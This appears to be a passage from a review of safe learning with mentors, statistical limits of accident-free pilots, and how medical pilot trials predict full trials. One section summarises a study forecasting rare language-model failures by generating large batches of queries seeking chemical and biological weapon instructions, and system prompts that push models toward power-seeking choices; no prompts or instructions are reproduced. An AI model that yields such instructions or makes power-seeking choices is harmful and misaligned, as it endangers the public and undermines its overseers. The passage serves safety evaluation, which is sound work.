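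Terrain suits this approach because neighbouring spots tend to have similar slopes. The two scanning rooms don't suit it, because their doors are identical but entering them has opposite consequences. The designers could fix this by including the warning sign in the robot's description of its situation, but they would first have to know that the sign matters.

### Asking a mentor

A robot with a mentor can learn about the door without using it. In Kosoy's version, the robot can delegate any decision to an advisor, who acts on its behalf while it watches. The advisor has to be "sane", which means that they never enter a trap and that, in every state, they choose a best long-term action with more than some minimum probability ε. The robot begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both an environment and the advisor's habits. It then repeats these steps:

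1. Draw a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and plan to follow its best policy for a fixed period.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take the same action according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities from what happened, and remove any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

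The robot can safely copy any action that a sane advisor might take, because such an action can't lead into a trap. Suppose the advisor in the CT hospital would use the shortcut on at least one trip in ten. Whenever the robot wants to use the door, it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor goes through, the room can't contain an MRI scanner. In the CT hospital, the chance that the advisor takes the long way 44 times in a row is less than 1 percent. If that happens, a robot that started with even odds becomes 99 percent sure that the room contains an MRI scanner.

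Kosoy proves that if the robot cares about roughly the next H steps, its regret is at most on the order of H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is on the order of H^(1/4) with high probability. For 100 million steps, that is a regret of one million and 100 delegations, ignoring all other factors, which can be very large. The bound on delegations grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so a list of hypotheses 100 times as long raises the bound by a factor of at least 1,000. The guarantee also requires the true environment to be on the list, and there is a small chance that the robot removes it by mistake.

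Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the finite list and let their agent consider every computable environment. The agent selects the most probable environments, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. If the designers make it pessimistic enough, it also has a high probability of never causing a given kind of event that has not happened before, even if nobody knew how to specify the event. No computer could run this agent exactly, but the result shows that protection against unforeseen traps is possible in principle.

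Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, that explores only by deferring to its mentor. They used a ten-by-ten grid with traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. Three agents designed to become optimal in every environment kept exploring until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred on about 7 percent of its steps and scored higher than all three. It also outscored its mentor, who knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The design protects Mentee only while it explores, so it can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own wrong conclusion.

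### When the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge a learner by its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. If μₜ(a) is the chance of getting through step t with action a, then

regret = Π μₜ(mentor's action) − Π μₜ(learner's action),

where Π multiplies the chances over all T steps. They assume "local generalization": if the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the additional risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

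Their first result is that, even with local generalization, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their example divides the range of possible situations into sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and one million steps, and the robot asks for help 100 times. It has to guess in nearly every section, and half of its guesses are wrong. With L = 1, each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the robot's chance of avoiding one over all the steps is about four in a million. The mentor knows the correct action in every section and never causes a catastrophe.

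The mentor's policy therefore has to be simple enough to learn. The positive results assume that the learner knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this set meets one of two conditions:

- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations in which the set allows every combination of answers. In this case, the situations also must not be too concentrated: no group of them may be more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some reference distribution.
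- It has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the situations can force on the best deterministic learner. In this case, the situations can come in any order.

The algorithm lets an ordinary learner propose an action. The robot takes that action only if the mentor chose it in an earlier situation within a set distance of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time, which keeps the learner accurate. The number of mistakes then stays small, and so does the harm from each one.

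*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents a version whose limit on requests grows more slowly with T, but whose bound on the added risk also falls more slowly. Suppose one number describes a situation, and the robot works for 100 million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks about one million times, or in 1 percent of steps, and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 1 percent. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bounds on both percentages shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)).

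| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Increase in T that cuts both bounds to a tenth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 1 million times |
| 5 | 1 trillion times |
| 10 | 10²² times |

Describing a hospital corridor surely takes more than ten numbers, so these rates are useless as forecasts. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce it. Their main contribution is a proof that the combination is possible. They also show that in an MDP with traps, the same algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's.

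"Goes to zero" refers here to the bound on the total added risk over a whole run, which is lower for longer runs. The operators fix the run length T in advance and set the algorithm's thresholds accordingly. Added risk is always measured relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the robot may cause one too.

### Requests for help as a difficulty measure

In some models, the number of requests for help measures exactly how hard a problem is. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, describes one called "Knows What It Knows", where the learner may answer "don't know" but may never answer wrongly. One of his examples can be adapted to a building with 1,024 doors, exactly one of which leads to a trap. A robot allowed one mistake needs no help, because it can assume every door is harmless until it finds the trap, but a robot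 allowed none has to ask up to 1,023 times.

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines a measure for a learner permitted up to k mistakes: the smallest total of mistakes and "don't know" answers that a deterministic learner can guarantee in the worst case. The paper also cites simple algorithms for a learner with N hypotheses, one of which is true. These give at most N − 1 "don't know" answers if k is zero, and at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) otherwise. For a million hypotheses, the limit is 999,999 "don't know" answers with no mistakes permitted, 2,000 with one and 300 with two. An operator can allow a mistake or two when the harm is a dented cart, but k has to be zero when a mistake could lead into a trap, because that harm cannot be undone.

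Operators can count a robot's requests for help during a supervised pilot without a complete MDP of the environment. The robot doesn't have to enter a trap during the pilot if the mentor is reliable and the robot asks whenever it should. If requests fall from 30 per 100 trips in the first week to three per 100 in the fourth, the robot has become familiar with most of what it encounters. If the rate is still 30 per 100 in the fourth week, the building is hard for this robot to learn.

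However, the number of requests depends on the mentor. With four possible actions, Kosoy's bound on requests is about 4.5 times as high if the advisor takes the best action 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one they would never take themselves. So it is safer for a nurse to show the robot what to do than to approve its proposals.

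The number of requests also depends on the robot's settings. If three numbers describe a situation, doubling the distance at which the robot treats situations as familiar can cut requests to an eighth, with no change in the building. The count may also be low because the robot fails to notice when a situation is new, and Plaut and colleagues call reliable detection of unfamiliar situations a major open problem. The random requests in their algorithm provide a partial check, because operators can compare the mentor's action with the one the robot would have taken.

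The count covers only situations the robot has already met, so a robot that has stopped asking questions in the basement may start again upstairs. The count also gives a question about a linen cupboard the same weight as one about the MRI room, so operators need to check what the robot asked about as well as how often.

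## What a pilot without accidents shows about rare harm

A short pilot can measure how often a robot asks for help, because it asks often, but serious injuries are much rarer. A robot that injures someone once in 10,000 trips on average has about a 90 percent chance of finishing a 1,000-trip pilot without injuring anyone. A hospital is therefore likely to see no injuries in a pilot even if the robot is fairly dangerous.

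### How long a clean record has to be

Let p be the probability of harm on each trip, and suppose that the trips are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the others. The chance of n trips without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To reveal the harm at least once with probability C, the pilot needs

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) trips.

With C at 95 percent, this comes to 59 trips if p is 5 percent, 299 if it is 1 percent, and about three million if it is one in a million.

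*A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (Viechtbauer, Smits and colleagues, 2015) recommends this calculation for finding unforeseen problems before a full study, such as a question that participants misread. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine* (Jebreen, Radwan and colleagues, 2024) used it to set the size of its questionnaire pilot at 59 people. A pilot of that size will probably reveal a problem that affects one person in twenty, but more often than not it will miss one that affects one in a hundred. If a study has ten unrelated problems that each affect one person in twenty, the pilot has about a 60 percent chance of finding all ten.

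The same formula shows what a clean record rules out. After n trips without harm, the highest plausible p is the one that would still produce such a record 5 percent of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trips without harm, the robot may still cause harm on up to three trips in 1,000. A hospital that allows one collision in 1,000 shifts needs about 3,000 shifts without a collision to show that the robot meets this limit. At three shifts a day, that takes almost three years.

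A robot can meet the limit and still be likely to fail such a test. If it collides with someone once in 2,000 shifts, which is half the permitted rate, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 shifts without a collision. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in 13,000. Testing an unsafe robot this way can also harm people, because a pilot long enough to rule out a given accident rate with 95 percent confidence would produce about three accidents on average if the robot had that rate.

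### What testing alone can establish

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this limit for aircraft software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

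Programmers usually repair software after each failure, and Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how much these repairs improve reliability. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. A robot that can learn to avoid a failure only after experiencing it would face similar delays.

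Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows down. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so programmers repair them first, and the remaining faults take longer to appear and matter less. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after a clean period t₀ the probability of a further clean period t is

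t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean trips, the chance that the next 1,000 will be clean is therefore 50 percent. The robot needs 9,000 clean trips to raise that chance to 90 percent. If a hospital follows a clean pilot of 1,000 trips with a deployment of 100,000, the formula gives a 1 percent chance that the whole deployment will be clean.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made similar calculations for driverless cars, using the accident rates of American drivers in 2013.

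| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single event to show that the cars' rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate a rate of this size to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that the cars' rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

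The mileages in the first two rows assume 95 percent confidence. The last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. It could cover the 3.9 million miles for injuries in two months, but that mileage would be enough only if the fleet injured nobody. A pilot can therefore provide useful evidence about common harms long before it provides any about rare ones.

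The same fleet would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. A critic on a mailing list for safety engineers called that figure silly, because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, which is a different question from whether a car already there in large numbers has proved safe. The larger fleet also doesn't make the measurement safer, because at the fatality rate of human driving, 8.8 billion miles means about 96 deaths, regardless of the number of cars.

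### How prior evidence shortens the test

Before a robot enters a hospital, its manufacturer has tested it elsewhere and may have sold similar machines for years. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the pilot's accident-free record, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

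Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method that asks for less, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim under test, which is that the rate is at most p. For a clean record, this is a prior in which a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than p, because such a bad system is the hardest to detect. After n clean trips, the assessor can be confident in the claim to at least the degree

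θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95 percent sure that the robot collides with someone in at most one shift in 1,000. If it is already 90 percent sure that the rate is at most one in 100,000, it needs about 750 shifts without a collision instead of 3,000. If it is only 10 percent sure, it needs 5,200. If it is close to 50 percent sure, it still needs about 3,000. Zhao and colleagues considered driverless cars, with a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. They found that showing the cars to be at least as safe as humans takes 69 million miles without a death if the assessor is already 90 percent sure that the cars meet the goal, and 476 million if the assessor is 10 percent sure.

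A fatal accident greatly increases the mileage needed. The least favourable prior becomes one in which good cars almost never kill anyone, so a death strongly suggests that the car isn't good. With θ at 90 percent, showing that a car causes at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes about 190 million miles without a death. According to Zhao and colleagues, if there is one death, it takes 3.9 billion miles.

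Zhao and colleagues suggest several ways to justify the 90 percent, including failure-free simulations and verification of a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, which may be simple enough to check thoroughly. Another is to look at similar systems that passed the same checks and see what fraction turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Littlewood and Strigini apply a formula to development methods that gives the next system a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n earlier systems succeeded and the assessor knows nothing else. Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90 percent.

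But "success" here means that an earlier robot met the goal of one collision in 100,000 shifts, and by the rule of three, showing that for one of the eight takes 300,000 shifts without a collision. The earlier systems also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Eight hospitals with wide corridors would be weak evidence about a hospital with narrow ones. A manufacturer with a long record in comparable buildings can shorten the pilot considerably, but the first hospital to buy a new kind of robot has few earlier results to use in the formula.

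### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Language models can provide more information, because testers can give a model the same query many times and measure how often it fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 would usually pass a single test, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

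Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among a large number of queries from a small sample. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of queries in the sample that score at least as high.
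4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives a score of ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In one, the Gumbel pattern, ln S falls along a nearly straight line once the scores are high enough. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this pattern here, but whether a particular set of queries follows it has to be checked with data.

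If elicitation probabilities are written as powers of 10, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is 10^−2.67, or 0.002. The forecast is 0.017 for the worst in 100,000 and 0.065 for the worst in a million. A model that looked safe in the sample would then give a harmful answer to the worst query in a million about once in 15 attempts.

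In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, to extract instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets. They also tested 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, to see which would lead it to choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

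| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (samples of 1,000) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |
| Share of queries above a set threshold (samples of 1,000) | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | factor of 11 | factor of 13,000 |

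A factor of 50 is a large error, although many of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were better with larger samples. When Jones and colleagues predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The line underestimated the highest probability in 34 percent of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72 percent.

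Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

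None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions, but the line depends on ten points, and a small error in its slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. If the exponent in the example shrank to 0.8 of its size at each step instead of two thirds, the worst query in a million would have a probability of 0.009, not 0.065. The method also can't predict a failure that has a separate cause and has left no trace in the sample. It is hard to apply to a robot, because nobody can repeat the same encounter in a corridor 100 times with the same people. The nearest substitute would be to record how close the robot came to each person, but that would only help with harms preceded by near misses.

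Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also sampled language models repeatedly, but without this kind of extrapolation. The study compared models on about 90 prompts, first with three answers per prompt and then with many more, some at settings that make answers more random. Models with similar scores in the short test sometimes had quite different failure rates in the long one. The extra sampling improves the estimate for those prompts, but it doesn't show how a model would respond to the worst prompt in a million.

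### Trials that are not independent

Thirty trips on the same day share staff, patients and a broken elevator. If the danger depends mainly on the day, 3,000 trips without an accident over 100 days are more like 100 trials than 3,000. By the rule of three, the pilot then rules out only dangers that arise on more than 3 percent of days, instead of those that arise on more than 0.1 percent of trips.

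Failures can also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models the chance of a failure as depending on whether the previous run failed. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails overall, but after a failure the next run also fails 90 percent of the time. Failures then come in groups of ten on average. The chance of 3,000 clean runs is 74 percent, compared with 5 percent if the runs were independent, so a clean record of that length is very weak evidence that the failure rate is lower than one in 1,000.

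Broadwater treats repeated answers from a language model as independent but warns that conditions on the provider's servers may link them, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Spreading a pilot over more days, wards and staff partly remedies this because it adds independent trials without adding trips.

### Conditions that change

All of these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A robot that learns breaks this assumption by design, because its policy in the tenth week differs from the one that ran without accidents in the first. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in it is a long period of use without failures. The same applies to whatever a robot learns. Users change as well. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries resemble the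 sample, but someone who wants dangerous instructions will adapt to the model's refusals. Developers can make their tests more realistic by sampling from recorded conversations, but those conversations still reflect past use.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car needs when an assessor is unsure whether such a change makes it more dangerous. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which was enough, with the strong prior, to show that it is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first city's because the strong prior applied only to the first city. The same figures apply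 when the software changes instead of the city.

Strigini agrees that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a manufacturer's evidence would be too weak even under unchanging conditions, it is too weak in practice.

### Failures that nobody records

A pilot may record no accidents only because nobody reported them. If staff report half of all collisions, the upper bound from the rule of three doubles to 6/n, and the hospital needs twice as many shifts without a report to get the same bound. Half is realistic for road traffic, where Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated 382 in total.

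If the recording equipment may be broken, more testing can lower the estimated risk only so far. Suppose the operators think there is a 10 percent chance that the robot is unsafe and an independent 10 percent chance that its collision sensor records nothing. However long the robot runs without a recorded collision, their estimate of the chance that it is unsafe should never fall below about 1 percent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubt had shifted to whether testers could trust the test set-up and the program that checks each result.

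Sometimes nobody can tell whether a failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses software that monitors a driverless car and intervenes when a planned manoeuvre looks unsafe. If the software brakes and no crash follows, either it prevented one or it raised a false alarm, and someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking. A hospital has the same problem whenever a nurse pulls a patient out of the robot's way.

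Salako and Muhammad also show that a vague record can make a system look better than a detailed one does. Suppose the monitor fails once after a long clean period. If the log records only that it failed, further clean operation can eventually restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log records that it missed a real danger, a cautious assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor's rare failures are all false alarms. In that case the miss proves that this monitor isn't good, and no amount of clean operation can restore confidence. The assessor needs separate evidence that even good monitors miss a real danger at some minimum rate.

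## How well pilot trials in medicine predict the full trial

Medical researchers often publish both a pilot and the larger trial that followed it, so others can check how well the first predicted the second. Most are randomised trials, meaning that researchers assign people by chance to a new treatment or a control, such as usual care, and compare the results. In an external pilot, they run a small version of the trial and set its data aside before the full trial begins. An internal pilot is the first phase of the full trial, and its data count towards the final result. Early trials to find a tolerable dose of a drug have a different purpose.

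### What a pilot can estimate

Researchers use pilots to estimate feasibility, variability and the size of the treatment's effect. Feasibility includes how many people agree to take part and how many stay to the end. Variability is how much results differ from person to person, usually measured by the standard deviation. Researchers use it to work out how many people the full trial needs. The effect is the difference between the average results of the treatment and control groups.

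Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, simulated thousands of pilot trials and recommended at least 35 people in each of two groups for estimating a standard deviation. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, they suggested about 60 per group.

Suppose a pilot has 70 people and 84 percent of them stay to the end. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from about 75 to 93 percent. That is precise enough to decide how many extra people to recruit to make up for dropouts. The same pilot estimates the standard deviation to within about 20 percent. The size of the full trial should grow with the square of the standard deviation, so an estimate that is 20 percent too low makes the trial about a third too small. This error is tolerable. In the simulations, even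 pilots with 20 people usually led to a full trial with at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the target effect, when the aim was 90 percent.

The effect is much harder to estimate, because the errors in two averages combine and the difference between the averages is usually small. With 35 people per group, the confidence interval extends

1.96 × √(2/35) = 0.47 standard deviations

on either side of the estimate. Many worthwhile treatments improve the average result by only 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. If the pilot's estimate is 0.3, the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.77. At the top of this range, a full trial of about 54 people would be enough, and at the bottom the treatment does harm. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 770 people per group, which is more than most full trials have.

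*Effects of Adding MedX Lumbar Extension or Deadlift Exercises* (2026) reports a pilot with 30 men who had chronic back pain. When the researchers used the pilot's effects to calculate the size of a full trial, they got anywhere from 24 to 279 people, depending on which outcome they used. They instead assumed a moderate effect, which required about 200 people.

### How a promising pilot leads to a small trial

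Researchers are more likely to run a full trial when the pilot's result looks good, and some good results are luck. Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, and researchers run a full trial only if a pilot with 35 people per group finds an effect at least that large. Half of such pilots pass, and their average measured effect is 0.49. A full trial needs 132 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.49, but 350 for the same chance of detecting the true effect. If researchers plan around the pilot's result and enroll 132, they have only a 41 percent chance of detecting the true effect.

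A pilot's estimated effect is also an unreliable basis for deciding whether to run the full trial. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* (Sim, 2019) cites simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which researchers proceed only if the pilot's effect exceeds 0.25 standard deviations. They would proceed with 19 percent of treatments with no effect and abandon 19 percent of treatments with a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, twice the threshold.

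Some researchers go on to a full trial if the pilot's confidence interval includes the effect they hope for. Sim points out that smaller pilots can meet this criterion more easily because their intervals are wider. In one pilot of splints for 12 stroke survivors, the intervals for four outcomes included the hoped-for improvement of 40 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that a full trial was justified. Most of those intervals also included a wide range of much smaller improvements.

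Large trials in general often find smaller effects than their planners expected. In *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (2024), this was true of 82 percent of the trials examined.

### Feasibility in 249 pairs of trials

The largest comparison of feasibility estimates is *Pilot Trial Characteristics, Postpilot Design Modifications, and Feasibility of Full-Scale Trials* (Ying and Ehrhardt, 2023), which matched 249 randomised pilots with the full trials that the same teams ran later. About 70 percent of the pairs tested behavioural treatments, such as stop-smoking programmes. The median pilot had 53 people and the median full trial had 264. Three quarters of the pilots took place at a single centre, while more than half of the full trials used several.

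Ying and Ehrhardt compared pilot and full trials on the share of screened people who joined, the number who joined per week, and the share who stayed to the end. They treated a full trial's figure as equivalent if it was within 10 percent of the pilot's.

| | Screened people who joined | People joining per week | People who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with data | 183 | 177 | 238 |
| Pilot | 47% (mean) | 1.7 (median) | 83.5% (mean) |
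| Full trial | 41% (mean) | 2.9 (median) | 84.2% (mean) |
| Full trial equivalent | 35 | 9 | 138 |
| Full trial better | 54 | 127 | 56 |
| Full trial worse | 94 | 41 | 44 |

The full trial did at least as well as the pilot in 89 of 183 pairs for screening, 136 of 177 for enrolment and 194 of 238 for retention. These counts help someone who wants to know whether a trial will get into trouble, but they overstate how well pilots predict, because a full trial that does much better than its pilot is also a wrong forecast. Only 19 percent of the pilots predicted screening to within 10 percent, while 5 percent predicted enrolment that closely and 58 percent predicted retention that closely.

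Enrolment rose mainly because the full trials had more sites. The median rate per site was 1.2 people per week in the pilots and 1.0 in the full trials. Additional sites may also explain the poorer screening, because they bring in a more varied group of people, some of whom do not qualify. After a single-site pilot, a full trial that also used one site was 1.5 times as likely to match or beat the pilot's screening rate as one that added sites. Retention was more likely to fall if the researchers added content to the treatment or scheduled more follow-up visits. Ying and Ehrhardt tested many such associations without correcting for the number of tests, so they regard the results as exploratory.

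Every pilot in the sample had led to a full trial, so the comparison can't show how often poor pilot results correctly stopped a trial, or how often they stopped one that would have worked. Many pilots don't lead to a full trial. For *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials*, von Klinggraeff, Dugger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 researchers about childhood obesity programmes. Those researchers had run 148 pilots in their careers and scaled up 59 percent of them.

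Pilots and full trials can also have similar averages even when individual pairs differ widely. Cooper, Whitehead and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilot trials useful for predicting randomisation and attrition rates*, studied 16 publicly funded British trials with external pilots. The dropout rate averaged only 4.4 percentage points lower in the full trial than in the pilot, but the range expected to contain 95 percent of the differences ran from 37 points lower to 28 points higher.

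In 10 of 13 pairs of pilot and main trials, the main trial's dropout rate fell within the pilot's confidence interval. The share of eligible people who joined fell within the interval in only 2 of 7 pairs. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for changes in conditions between the two trials. In the pair with the largest difference, fewer eligible patients turned up than the pilot had suggested, so staff worked harder to recruit the ones who did.

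### Effects that shrink at scale

A change in conditions can also make a treatment less effective. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, compared 39 trials of programmes against childhood obesity with their pilots. They looked for features that might make a pilot's result hard to repeat, and measured how the effect changed when the full trial lacked one of them.

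| Feature of the pilot | Pairs with the feature | Change in effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert people delivered the programme | 19 | −0.33 | −0.56 to −0.09 |
| Staff had more support in delivering it | 13 | −0.35 | −0.64 to −0.05 |
| The programme was shorter | 15 | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.19 |
| Measurements were less reliable | 4 | −0.36 | −0.63 to −0.09 |
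| Participants were unrepresentative | 3 | −0.07 | −0.27 to 0.14 |

The first four losses are large for this field. A later review, *Influence of pilot and small trials in meta-analyses of behavioral interventions* (Beets, Weaver and colleagues, 2023), found an average effect of 0.25 in pilots and 0.12 in trials with more than 370 people. A loss of 0.33 is larger than the average pilot's entire effect.

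In one pair from the 2020 study, a researcher trained in physical education taught the pilot's lessons, and ordinary classroom teachers taught them in the full trial. When experts delivered the programme in both trials, the effect fell by only 0.02 on average. This suggests that expertise mattered, although nobody assigned these features at random, and the pilots that had them were mostly small.

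Most of the 24 researchers von Klinggraeff and colleagues interviewed agreed that pilots tend to exaggerate effects. They blamed close supervision by the research team, reliance on subjective measures and highly motivated volunteers, whom one interviewee called "the cream of the crop". Fifteen also considered pilot work essential for winning funding for a larger trial, which gives researchers an incentive to produce good results.

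The environment of a school programme includes the teachers who run it and the families who take part. A pilot with expert teachers and willing families tests the programme in an easier environment than the full trial will. A larger pilot of the same kind would only measure that easier environment more precisely.

Two further comparisons show that losing the pilot's favourable features explains only part of the drop in effect. Beets, von Klinggraeff and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of risk of generalizability biases in adult obesity interventions*, examined 114 pairs of trials. The effect fell by an average of 0.41 when the full trial dropped one of these features, and by 0.15 in pairs without any. von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024), in *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, found 69 pairs on smoking, alcohol, violence and sexually transmitted infections,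 and could analyse 47 of them. The effect fell by an average of 0.38 in pairs where a feature was dropped and 0.24 in pairs without any. Even without the favourable features, the full trials in these two comparisons kept only a third to a half of the pilot's effect.

Selection probably explains some of the remaining loss. A trial with 61 people, the median for pilots in the 2023 review, reaches statistical significance only if its observed effect is at least about 0.5. If researchers mainly publish and follow up significant results, the pilots that lead to full trials will show inflated effects even if they took place under realistic conditions.

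Physical activity programmes differ in how much of their effect they keep when scaled up. *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up* (2021) reports that one programme kept 31 percent of its earlier effect, while another kept 69 percent after 12 weeks and 106 percent after a year. Losses may differ for drugs, since a pill has the same ingredients whoever hands it out. But *Expected versus observed effect sizes for survival endpoints* (2025) notes that more than half of late-stage cancer trials miss their main goal, often after favourable early trials. A hospital robot is probably more like a school programme than a drug, because its results depend on how staff treat it.

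### Whether pilots should estimate effects at all

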